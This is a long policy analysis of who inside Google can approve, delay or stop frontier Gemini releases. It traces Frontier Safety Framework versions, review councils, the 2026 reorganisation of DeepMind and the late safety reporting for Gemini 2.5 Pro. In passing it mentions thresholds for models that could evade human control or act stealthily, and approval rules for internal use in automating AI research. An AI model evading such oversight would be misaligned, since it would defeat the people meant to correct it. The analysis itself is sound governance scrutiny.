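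The framework requires the approval only for a model that has reached a threshold. If the assessment finds that a model has reached none, Google treats the risk as acceptable, and the framework requires no further decision. A finding of "not reached" can therefore matter as much as the approval itself, but the framework identifies whoever makes that finding only as "we".

### Four versions of the approval rule

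In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the names of the approving bodies that the previous version had listed.

| Version | Who approves | What needs approval | Putting a model on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | For response plans, bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council; for safety cases, "the appropriate corporate governance body" | Response plans, and safety cases before general public release | A response plan "may involve" a hold on deployment or development |
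| 3.0, September 2025 | "The appropriate governance function" | Safety cases before external deployment and, for AI research risks, large-scale internal deployment | Not mentioned |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "The appropriate governance function" | Remaining risk before external deployment and, for AI research and misalignment risks, high-risk internal deployment | Not mentioned |

The approval requirement has become broader. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before general public release, which left out restricted releases to selected customers. Since version 3.0 the requirement has covered all external deployments and some internal ones, and version 3.1 extended it to the TCLs. The previous version also introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which allowed Google to accept a risk on other grounds. Version 3.1 closed this loophole by removing "for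 example".

Over the same period the rule became harder to trace. Version 2.0 named three councils that outsiders could ask about. It did not specify which had final approval, because the words "such as" and "and/or" allowed any one of them, or another body, to approve a plan. Version 2.0 also assigned the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how Google carried out the framework, a task that version 3.0 gave to unnamed "corporate governance bodies".

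Google has weakened its language on holds. It first said that it would put a model on hold or add protocols, then that it might, and later stopped mentioning holds. Under version 3.1, Google can still refuse to release a model, since a deployment that needs approval cannot go ahead without it. But nothing replaces the explicit statement that Google might stop development.

Google published the latest version, 3.1, without a separate announcement. It marked the blog post on version 3.0 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) as updated the same day.

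### The councils and forums

Outside the framework, Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, assigns model launches to "Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". This is the clearest public statement of who approves a Gemini release. Google does not name the forum's members, its chair, or the person or body it reports to, and does not give its voting rule. The forum may be the "appropriate governance function", but Google has not said so. A year earlier, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) attributed launch decisions to "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI", who may or may not be the forum's members.

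The Responsibility and Safety Council has a longer public record. In a letter to the British government, Google DeepMind (2023) described it as a rotating group of the lab's senior leaders that had met regularly for more than five years. The council recommended whether to go on developing or deploying a model, and on what conditions. Its members met before the first Gemini release to learn how to interpret the coming test results, according to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

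Google has since described the council's power in several ways. *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on an image generator, says the council reviews a model's performance "to make release decisions". *Gemini 2.5* says it receives test results during the release review. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) write that it reviews assessments and puts safeguards in place. As of March 2026, Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* described the council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. The page named Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs.

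The council may have lost its decision-making power when Google set up the Launch Review forum, or *Imagen 3* may use "decisions" loosely. Most descriptions of the council, including the most recent, fit an advisory body.

Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that the council makes "recommendations on safety measures". Legg was a co-author, so this is his own account of the council's power. Two months earlier, version 2.0 had listed the council among the bodies that could approve a response plan, a role it kept on paper for less than eight months.

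Google, the parent company, had two more councils. In 2023 it had a Responsible AI Council of senior executives, which assessed new and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. The other, the Trust & Compliance Council, appears in version 2.0. Both gave Google's managers a formal role in decisions about DeepMind's models. Google's 2026 description of its governance forums omits both, along with the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council.

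The AGI Futures Council, which Google does mention there, is the only one of these bodies known to include Alphabet directors, who sit on it with members of Google's senior management. The council gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, from technical safety to international standards. It gives some directors a regular occasion to hear about AI risk, which the charters of Alphabet's audit and risk committees do not guarantee. Google does not describe the council as having a role in individual releases.

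Google reviews its trained models separately from the applications built on them, such as the Gemini app. According to *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models, Google's AI Principles team assessed products before launch, in addition to the model review. The product review of the Gemini Ultra version that businesses would use through Google's cloud led to extra safeguards and further safety tests on business data. By 2026 a central team of risk experts and several application forums shared this work. Their requirements depend on the product, so an application for minors may need parental controls.

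A refusal by the Launch Review forum would keep the model out of all products, while a refusal at the application stage would presumably keep it out of only one. However, most of the detail Google has published about launch requirements concerns applications.

| Body | Known members | What it does | Answers to | Latest evidence | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum (DeepMind) | None | Approves model releases | Unknown | February 2026 | Stated by the company |
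| "Appropriate governance function" | None | Approves the remaining risk of models at a threshold | Unknown | April 2026 | Stated by the company; identity unknown |
| Responsibility and Safety Council (DeepMind) | Ibrahim and King, with rotating senior leaders | Advises; made "release decisions" in one 2024 report | Unknown | March 2026 | Stated by the company, inconsistently |
| AGI Safety Council (DeepMind) | Legg | Recommends | Unknown | March 2026 | Stated by the company |
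| AGI Futures Council (Google and Alphabet) | Unnamed senior managers and directors | Recommends | Advises the board and management | February 2026 | Stated by the company |
| Trust & Compliance Council (Google) | None | Could approve response plans | Unknown | February 2025 | Stated by the company; current role unknown |
| Application reviews (Google) | None | Review each product before launch | Unknown | February 2026 | Stated by the company; power to block unknown |

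None of these links is firm, because no row has the grade "shown by a dated decision". Google has released many models since these bodies began work, but it has not published an approval, refusal or objection under any of their names.

The evidence about what the reviewers learn is somewhat better. *Gemini 2.5* describes "arms-length" assurance evaluations, run by a group separate from the model's developers to inform release decisions. The developers see the general findings but not the individual test questions, so they cannot train the model to pass. The results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council. Carla lacked this sort of feedback. It is not public whether the Launch Review forum receives the same results in full or a summary from the team that wants to launch. Google (2025) told the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that outside testers' results also go to unnamed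 "governance groups".

### If the AGI Safety Council objected

Suppose a new Gemini model does well on the hacking tests. Legg's council believes the model has reached the cyber CCL and objects to its release, but the Launch Review forum approves the release.

The two bodies might disagree about whether the model has reached the CCL, and Google does not say who would settle the dispute. If the forum's view prevailed, the framework would require neither a safety case nor approval by the "appropriate governance function", and the council's objection would have no formal effect.

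The forum and the council might instead agree that the model has reached the CCL but disagree about the safety case. The outcome would depend on which of them is the "appropriate governance function". It is probably the forum, because in the 2026 progress report the forum approves and the council only recommends. If so, the release goes ahead against the council's advice. But version 2.0 treated the council as a possible approver, and Google may still give it that role when the risk is severe. In that case the release would break Google's own framework.

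Version 3.1 mentions "escalation procedures", so one side could presumably take the matter higher. Google has not published where it would go, but the ordinary reporting line suggests the head of DeepMind and then Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis in August 2026, reports to Pichai. Pichai could therefore probably decide either way. This link is graded "inferred". The AGI Futures Council could discuss the case, but Google does not describe it as a place to appeal.

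It is just as uncertain whether Pichai could approve a model himself if the forum refused it. Google says that the forum approves releases, but this does not establish that the forum can block them.

### Stopping a training run

The forum has nothing to approve while a model is still in training. In 2023 the Responsibility and Safety Council could at least recommend against a model's "further development". In the same letter, Google DeepMind said it was exploring a scheme in which staff would assign each frontier model to a risk category before training, then check during training that it was not becoming much more capable than they had predicted. An expert committee could relax the safeguards afterwards. Version 3.1 does not include this scheme. Google manages risk during development "as appropriate", and the only full assessment with a fixed deadline is due before the first external release.

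One condition in version 3.1 does apply to training. If a model is at a threshold, Google counts its risk as acceptable for "further development" only if the weights are secure enough. This implies that training should pause when security falls short, although Google does not state this in the framework. Google may also decide that its existing security is adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models. Further development does not require the deployment safeguards or the governance function's approval.

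The published procedure names no body with the power to stop a training run that a researcher thinks has become dangerous. The managers who assign staff and computing power, up to the head of the lab and Pichai, can surely stop one. Their authority comes from running the company, not from the framework, so its evidence grade is "inferred".

### Use inside Google

Version 3.1 allows most internal use without special approval. If a model could help outsiders build weapons or break into computer systems, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external releases. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

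When the danger comes from automated AI research or from a model that might evade human control, the "appropriate governance function" must also approve high-risk internal deployments. Google defines these as uses that could enable severe threats, and its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. Version 3.0 had applied the requirement to "large scale" internal deployments. The new test fits the danger better, because a small team can do great damage with a model that controls security systems. It is also harder to apply, because somebody has to classify each use instead of counting users from the usage data.

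Google told the OECD that it tests a product internally before giving it to outsiders, but it promises a full capability assessment only before the first external deployment. This timing is a weakness because engineers could use a new model for high-risk work before anyone had established that it had reached a threshold and that the work needed approval. Staff may well assess a model earlier, but the framework does not require them to.

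The threshold for speeding up AI research has a similar problem, because since version 3.0 a model reaches it only after it has been used to accelerate progress substantially. In version 2.0 it was enough that the model "can or has been used" to do so. Approval under this threshold therefore cannot come before the internal use that first accelerates the research. The stealth TCL might involve the governance function sooner, but it measures a different capability.

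### Whether Google should name the bodies

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework adds a three-sentence section on governance. Google describes a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", with responsibilities defined at all levels and legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, calls the section "thin". The section leaves out who is responsible for which decision, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree.

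The post's author considers the new version of the framework an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the stronger security standard, and welcomes Google's choice not to write a separate framework for regulators. The author also complains that Google does not specify when it will consult outside experts or what it will show them, and notes that Google now calls itself "Google" in the framework, where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". The change could mean that responsibility has moved to the parent company, but it is weak evidence for that.

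Leaving the bodies unnamed is reasonable for several reasons. Companies often rename and merge committees, so a framework that named them would soon be out of date. Google's own councils, for example, changed between 2023 and 2026. Different risks also call for different experts, and a fixed list might send a question about biological weapons to people who know mostly about software. Publishing the members' names could expose them to lobbying or threats. If the framework named the committees, a routine change to one could also become a breach of California's Senate Bill 53.

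These reasons justify leaving out names, and perhaps committee titles, but not what happens when a reviewer says no. Google could state, without identifying anybody, that a refusal by the governance function is final, or that only the chief executive may overrule it and must record why. The charter for Meta's privacy programme protects the outside assessor in this way, whoever holds that job.

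## The August 2026 reorganisation of Google DeepMind

If Google's reviewers disagreed about releasing a Gemini model, the dispute would probably go to the head of DeepMind and then to Sundar Pichai. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, replaced him as head, with the title of senior vice president rather than chief executive. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people, whose work includes testing models for dangerous capabilities, from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying.

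### Who reported to whom

Kavukcuoglu had two bosses from June 2025 until the August 2026 memos left him with one. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) describes a memo in which Pichai made him Google's chief AI architect, a new post reporting directly to Pichai. He stayed on as DeepMind's chief technology officer and reported to Hassabis in that job.

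| | Before 5 August 2026 | Since 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Google DeepMind | Hassabis, chief executive, under Pichai | Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president, under Pichai |
| Gemini development | Kavukcuoglu, under Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu, under Pichai |
| Building Gemini into Google's products | Kavukcuoglu, as chief AI architect, under Pichai | No change |
| Hassabis's part in the lab | Runs it | Chairs it and advises its leaders |
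| Chief scientist of Google DeepMind | Jeff Dean | No successor named in the memos |

In a listed company, the chair leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis do not mention a board for Google DeepMind, and both describe Hassabis's future work with the lab's leaders as advising, which is the weakest power a reviewer can have. Hassabis also expects to work closely with Pichai on strategic questions about AGI, so he may still be able to talk Pichai out of a dangerous plan. Hassabis had come to prefer such personal influence to a governance board, but until August he also had a chief executive's authority.

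Kavukcuoglu's remit covers Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis wrote about safety reviews, the councils or release approvals. In his own memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, that his main concern was the "ambitious Gemini roadmap", and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

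A Google spokesperson said that Kavukcuoglu will have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). This is the closest Google has come to naming the person who would settle a dispute about a model, and the link's grade is "stated by the company". Google did not define "major decisions", so it is unclear whether they include overruling the Launch Review forum, which approves Gemini releases. Pichai, who is Kavukcuoglu's superior, could still overrule him.

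If the spokesperson's statement covers releases, the person who rules on objections to a Gemini model is also in charge of building it. Hassabis was responsible for Gemini too, but less directly, and he could hear Kavukcuoglu argue for a release and the safety staff argue against it. Since August, the nearest manager above both sides who does not run Gemini himself has been Pichai, who also runs the rest of Google.

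### How much changed in practice

Several accounts suggest that the memos formalised an existing arrangement. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that he had been handing Gemini and consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. The Information concluded in its newsletter *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* that the announcement "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu had been running the lab day to day.

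This is probably right about daily work. It matters less for the authority to stop a model, because a manager who has delegated a task can still step in when something goes wrong. Before August, Hassabis could overrule his chief technology officer at any time, and now he can't.

There is some evidence that Hassabis had resisted Google's commercial plans. Cai recalls an earlier Reuters investigation which found that he had worked against projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue or helped it in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. This shows that the head of the lab was sometimes willing to oppose its parent company, though none of it concerns a dangerous model.

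Accounts of why Hassabis left the job differ. Albergotti's sources said that nobody had pushed him out and that he took little satisfaction in being a technology executive. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarises a press report, based on a dozen insiders, that linked the change to executives' frustration with him. Both may be true, since people who know what Hassabis wanted may not know what other executives wanted. If Hassabis left the job because he slowed down commercial work, his successor, Kavukcuoglu, has reason to think that holding back a model would put his own job at risk.

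### The pressure to catch up

Pichai told staff in his memo, "We have to accelerate all this work." Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by then, and Albergotti estimated that the company's models were roughly six months behind the best at coding. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

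The company had also pledged up to $205 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. In July, Alphabet reported that quarterly revenue had risen 24% to $120 billion, but capital spending had made its free cash flow negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

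Well-known researchers were also leaving. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Dean left on the day of the reorganisation to found the company Discovery Loop with three colleagues. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two announcements were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company he could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

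Google has not attributed the reorganisation to the delays. Cai, who interviewed seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development, linked it to the effort to regain the lead, and one executive told Albergotti that colleagues expected it to speed up AI development. The commercial motive is therefore well supported, but its grade is still "reported by others".

This pressure falls on Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say. Google has put him in charge of a product line that is already late, and any safety staff who object would be asking him to delay it further. He might still accept their objection, and a delay would do less harm to Google than to its specialist rivals if Hill-Smith is right that Google could do well in AI without having the best model. But the memos measure Kavukcuoglu's success by progress on Gemini, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentions any circumstances in which he should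 slow down.

### London and California

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London, where Hassabis works, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. They also thought the lab had become less independent by losing its own chief executive. One called the change "a small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Bloomberg's reporters also described Google as concentrating its AI leadership in California, citing Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads a major coding project and had moved there from Britain. People familiar with the lab told Bloomberg that running Gemini from two continents had complicated decisions since the 2023 merger.

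Google denied that power was shifting to Mountain View. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

The denial may be accurate about where most of the leaders work, but it is harder to reconcile with Google's own statement to Reuters, because Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say, works in California. His location matters less to the control chain than his reporting line. He would still report to Pichai if he worked in London, as Hassabis did when he ran the lab there.

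The claim of separate leadership is also weaker than it sounds. Two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told an all-staff meeting on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind and join Google's corporate structure. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about these changes.

### Sergey Brin's informal role

Sergey Brin holds no executive post at Google, but he helps build Gemini. When asked at an event in June how he divided the work with Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis, he said he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and his team, sometimes disruptively, while Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got results from them. Kavukcuoglu's desk is next to Brin's, according to the report that OODA Loop summarises.

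Cai's sources describe a more forceful role for Brin. In April he addressed hundreds of employees and urged DeepMind to move faster. One source said he had used his standing as a founder to steer resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Another said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google declined to comment on Brin's recent involvement or to make him available for an interview.

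Brin has power over Pichai as a director and major shareholder, and he also talks directly to the people who train the models. An engineer would find a suggestion from him hard to ignore, whatever its formal status.

He is reportedly interested in recursive self-improvement, one of the few areas where Google's safety framework restricts internal use. The members of the unnamed "governance function" that approves such uses could have to judge work that one of Alphabet's two most powerful shareholders had requested.

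Brin has confirmed that he is closely involved with Gemini. One anonymous source claims that he redirects resources, and any power to halt a model is inferred from his votes and influence. In all these accounts he is pressing staff to go faster. He could presumably use the same influence to slow or stop a model if he became worried about it, but no public source describes him stopping one.

### The transfer of the responsibility team

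The Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo first reported the transfer, which was set for early September, after seeing an internal email that announced it and posts from an internal message board. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarised her report on 27 August, and DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) did so a day later. The accounts agree, but both summaries rely on her report, so they do not independently confirm it.

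In a statement printed in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google said that it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" and strengthening their ability to inform safety. It did not dispute the transfer, so the evidence for the decision to move the team is close to firm. The staff's reaction is still graded "reported by others".

The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which is needed to judge whether a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Some of its members may be the "arms-length" evaluators whose results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council, but Google has not said so.

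The team will now be part of Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. In April the head of that organisation was Kent Walker, the executive who defended the Pentagon agreement to employees. The team's results might still go to the same reviewers, but the managers who set its priorities and budget will belong to a department whose main job is to deal with governments and the public.

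Members of the team told managers that the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, and feared they would then no longer know which questions to ask. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. The staff therefore had little choice, but this doesn't show that their objections were correct, since people often have reasons unrelated to safety for disliking a move.

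Google did not have to amend its Frontier Safety Framework to make this change, because the framework does not assign the tests to a particular department.

### More independent or further away

There is a good case for not having evaluators report to the people who build the models. If the team had stayed in DeepMind, its managers would have answered to Kavukcuoglu, whose main concern is delivering Gemini and who could have influenced their budgets and promotions. Now that the team is in global affairs, a warning could presumably reach Pichai without passing through anyone responsible for the launch.

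But independence did not help Carla, the safety officer in the invented lab, when the new test result never reached her. The evaluators' independence will be of little use if the Gemini team can decide which versions of a model the evaluators see and when.

Global affairs also has its own interests. A finding that Gemini could help someone make a nerve agent would be awkward for colleagues who are telling legislators that Google's safeguards work. They would also suffer if Google released the model and somebody used it that way, so they have a reason to support a delay too. They have less reason to support publication, because a lobbying department gains little from a paper that describes a weakness in its own company's product.

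In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI research teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Pichai put it in *Building for our AI future*. Two years later it moved responsibility staff out again to bring them closer to other responsibility teams. Being close to developers and being close to other responsibility teams can both help, but Google has not explained why it now values the latter more, or how the team will keep the benefits of working near developers.

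Google had placed AI reviewers in global affairs before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a press report from January 2024, describes a small team there called Responsible Innovation that checked internal projects against Google's AI Principles. The team lost its leader and Google restructured it, even though it sat outside the research groups. A spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form. This is only one case, and the report does not establish that the team's place in global affairs caused these changes.

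The two readings predict different things:

| What to look for | If the team is more independent | If the team is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | It gets each new version when the developers do, including versions used only inside Google | It waits for the Gemini team to hand a version over |
| Computing power | It has its own allocation | It has to ask DeepMind for chips |
| Publication | It publishes some findings that embarrass Google | Its papers become rarer or avoid Gemini |
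| Route of the results | They go straight to whoever approves the release | Policy managers edit or summarise them first |
| A disputed release | Google delays or changes a model after the team objects | Google releases the model before the team has finished testing |

Computing power is a particular concern because Google is short of it. One of Cai's sources said the cloud division and DeepMind had already been at odds over the supply of the company's AI chips. A testing team in a third department may be given the lowest priority. Managers can promise the team access, computing power and freedom to publish, but it can rely on that promise only if it has a way to enforce it when a launch is close.

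Outsiders can observe only part of this. They can count the team's papers and compare the safety reports on models released before and after the transfer, checking how much the reports disclose about weapons tests and whether they give each test's date and model version. But a change in the framework or in the model could also alter a report. Outsiders would learn more from a single dated case in which the team objected and the release changed, but Google would have to disclose it or somebody would have to leak it.

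### The councils after August

In March 2026, Google DeepMind said that its two safety councils worked closely together. Judging by her title, vice president for responsibility, Helen King probably moved to global affairs with the responsibility team. Some of the nontechnical teams that left DeepMind may have reported to Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, but it is not public whether her own post moved.

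| Body | Chair or leader before August | Did that person change department? | Public confirmation since 5 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | King and Ibrahim | King probably did (inferred); Ibrahim unknown | None |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | No move reported | None |
| Launch Review forum | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| AGI Futures Council | Unknown | Unknown | None |
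| Trust & Compliance Council | Unknown | Unknown | None; last named in February 2025 |

If King did move, the Responsibility and Safety Council either has a co-chair from outside the lab or needs a new co-chair. DeepMind's health reviewers lost their role in 2018 when Google moved the team they were reviewing. This time Google has moved the reviewers' own staff. It has not said whether the council still meets.

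## Gemini releases from 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4

If Google's councils and forums influence releases, some of that influence should show in the dates and documents of particular models. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, three weeks before it published a model card, a short document on what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed a June 2026 launch and may never have been released. Google gave Gemini 4 to selected security specialists first, in the autumn of 2026, and to other customers later.

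### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

| Date in 2025 | Google's label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | Developers and paying subscribers could use the model |
| Late March | Experimental | Google opened it to users of the free Gemini app |
| 4 April | Preview | Google began charging developers for it |
| 16 April | Preview | Google published a model card |
| 9 May | Preview | Google updated the card |
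| 17 June | Generally available | Google published the fuller technical report |

The public therefore had the model for 22 days before the card appeared and for 84 days before the technical report did. In early April Tulsee Doshi, who ran product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card yet because the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The card came out two months before general availability. The technical report did wait until after it, and Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the next technical report would come "after the 2.5 series is made generally available".

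Critics said Google had broken two promises. In July 2023, it and six other companies had told the White House they would publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases of models more powerful than those then at the frontier. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had agreed to be open about how it assesses its models' risks and to explain how governments and other outsiders take part.

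In August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and TIME magazine broke the story. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's online safety. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which government bodies and other outsiders test each model, and when. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

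Google has a fair defence on the Seoul promise. The text sets no deadline for publication and lets companies withhold some sensitive information, so a June report can satisfy it. Google's position on the 2023 promise is weaker. It described 2.5 Pro in its own model card as its most advanced model for complex tasks, and a model that anyone can open in a free app is hard to call anything but a public release. The 2023 promise has no deadline either, but a report is much less useful once millions of people have been using the model for three months.

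### How a label can postpone a duty

Google used the label "experimental" to tell users that it might change the model without notice. The label also determined when the full report was due, because Google had tied the report to general availability, a status that Google itself assigns. Between March and June, the number of people who could misuse the model depended on access and price, not on the label.

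Google had a practical reason for waiting. It replaced the March version in May and again in June, so a long report on the first version would soon have described a model that nobody could use any more. But these replacements also count against Google, because the June report described a later version than the one Google released in March. A short report on each version would have solved both problems, and the updated model cards partly did this.

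Google concluded that 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical capability level (CCL), so no safety case was due. If the model had reached one, Google could have argued that the "experimental" label also postponed the need for approval, because the framework in force that spring required approval only before general availability. Version 3.0 of the framework closed that gap in September 2025, less than a month after the lawmakers' letter, though nothing public connects the two.

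Nobody has said who chose the label. Doshi explained it to a reporter but may not have chosen it, and the card includes the model's status but not who decided on it. It could have been a product manager, the Gemini team's leaders or a review body. Whoever it was could delay Google's fullest public account of the risk tests by nearly three months, and perhaps nobody at Google thought of this as a safety decision.

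Google now has less room to do this. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, but the law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A company would struggle to fit an "experimental" release into that exemption if it offered the model in a free consumer app or charged for it.

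Google's practice had begun to change before the law took effect. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview, and the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* set out the framework tests for that model in a separate document. The report covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, AI research, harmful manipulation and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment. Its content is what the critics of 2.5 Pro had asked for, but it still describes the assessment as Google's own, one that "we conducted".

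### The model that did not arrive

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Sundar Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it did not. According to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 16 July that the model was months behind schedule, citing ten current and former employees. June had ended only two weeks before, so Google must also have missed at least one earlier internal date.

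Staff attributed the delay to the model's coding ability. In late June Google changed Gemini's training data to improve its coding, but the results fell short of expectations. Gestión's *Google retrasa lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro y aumenta inquietud por competencia* (2026), the Peruvian newspaper's version of the Bloomberg story, reports that the delay frustrated engineers, researchers and managers, many of whom worried that Google was losing ground. None of these accounts mentions a failed safety test or an objection from a reviewer.

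A second explanation is the number of people involved. In *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 杨 adds from the same reporting that a Gemini release passes through many layers of interested parties because Google has to fit the model into Search, Maps, YouTube and other products. Former employees compared the process to trying to boil an ocean. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android group were each building their own AI coding tools. Sergey Brin and others had pushed for faster work on coding, but rivalry between internal factions had held them back.

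That last detail is a reason to be cautious about accounts of Brin's informal power, since he couldn't get the company to move as fast as he wanted on a subject he cared about. Others slowed him down just by carrying on with their own plans, using their own teams and budgets, so they didn't need a veto. An organisation like this can delay almost any project even if nobody in it has the authority to stop one.

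The same article contains a rare example of Google restricting a model's internal use. At an early stage, the company limited how employees could use Gemini to write or analyse code, because it feared that proprietary code would leak into training data. It did so even though at least some engineers wanted to experiment with the model, and it later relaxed the rule. Who set the rule is not public, and the evidence grade is "reported by others". The rule was meant to protect trade secrets, but Google evidently has the means to enforce such a limit and could use them for a dangerous model.

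A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models", testing 3.5 Pro with partners, and "productively engaged with the U.S. government". 杨 reports that the talks with the government were about model testing and wider rules for the industry. By then, OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 after government requests, and Anthropic had switched off its two most advanced models after an export control order on 12 June. Officials may also have asked Google to wait, but Google didn't say so, and its employees blamed the coding results.

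It is unclear what happened to 3.5 Pro. In July it appeared briefly on Arena, a site where the public tries out models, and a user who posted a screenshot said it was gone within 30 minutes. On 11 August, IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) relayed a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model internally and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. Google is not known to have confirmed this. Its next flagship, announced on 30 September, was a Gemini 4 model, which fits SemiAnalysis's account. But Google could equally have kept training the same model and renamed it, since a version number is little guide to which weights a model uses. The claim that Google shelved 3.5 Pro is therefore "reported by others", and who made that decision is "unknown".

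A model that never launches also gets no published safety report. Google was letting partners test 3.5 Pro in July, so either it had finished the full capability assessment by then or it was relying on the framework's exception for small private releases. In both cases, Google could have unpublished results showing how dangerous 3.5 Pro was.

### Why a delay does not prove a veto

Google kept 3.5 Pro, a flagship product, off the market for months while rivals released theirs and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% on the news. The delay shows that Google can hold a model back. But if the people who built 3.5 Pro held it back themselves because they thought it wasn't good enough, the delay did not test anyone's authority to stop them.

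A missed release date can have several causes that look the same from outside, because in each case a spokesperson says that testing continues. The developers may be dissatisfied with the model, a product team may not be ready for it, there may be too few chips to serve it to customers, a government may have asked for time, or a safety reviewer may have refused to sign. Only the reviewer's refusal would be evidence about whether the councils and forums can stop a model, and only if somebody had pressed for release and the refusal had held.

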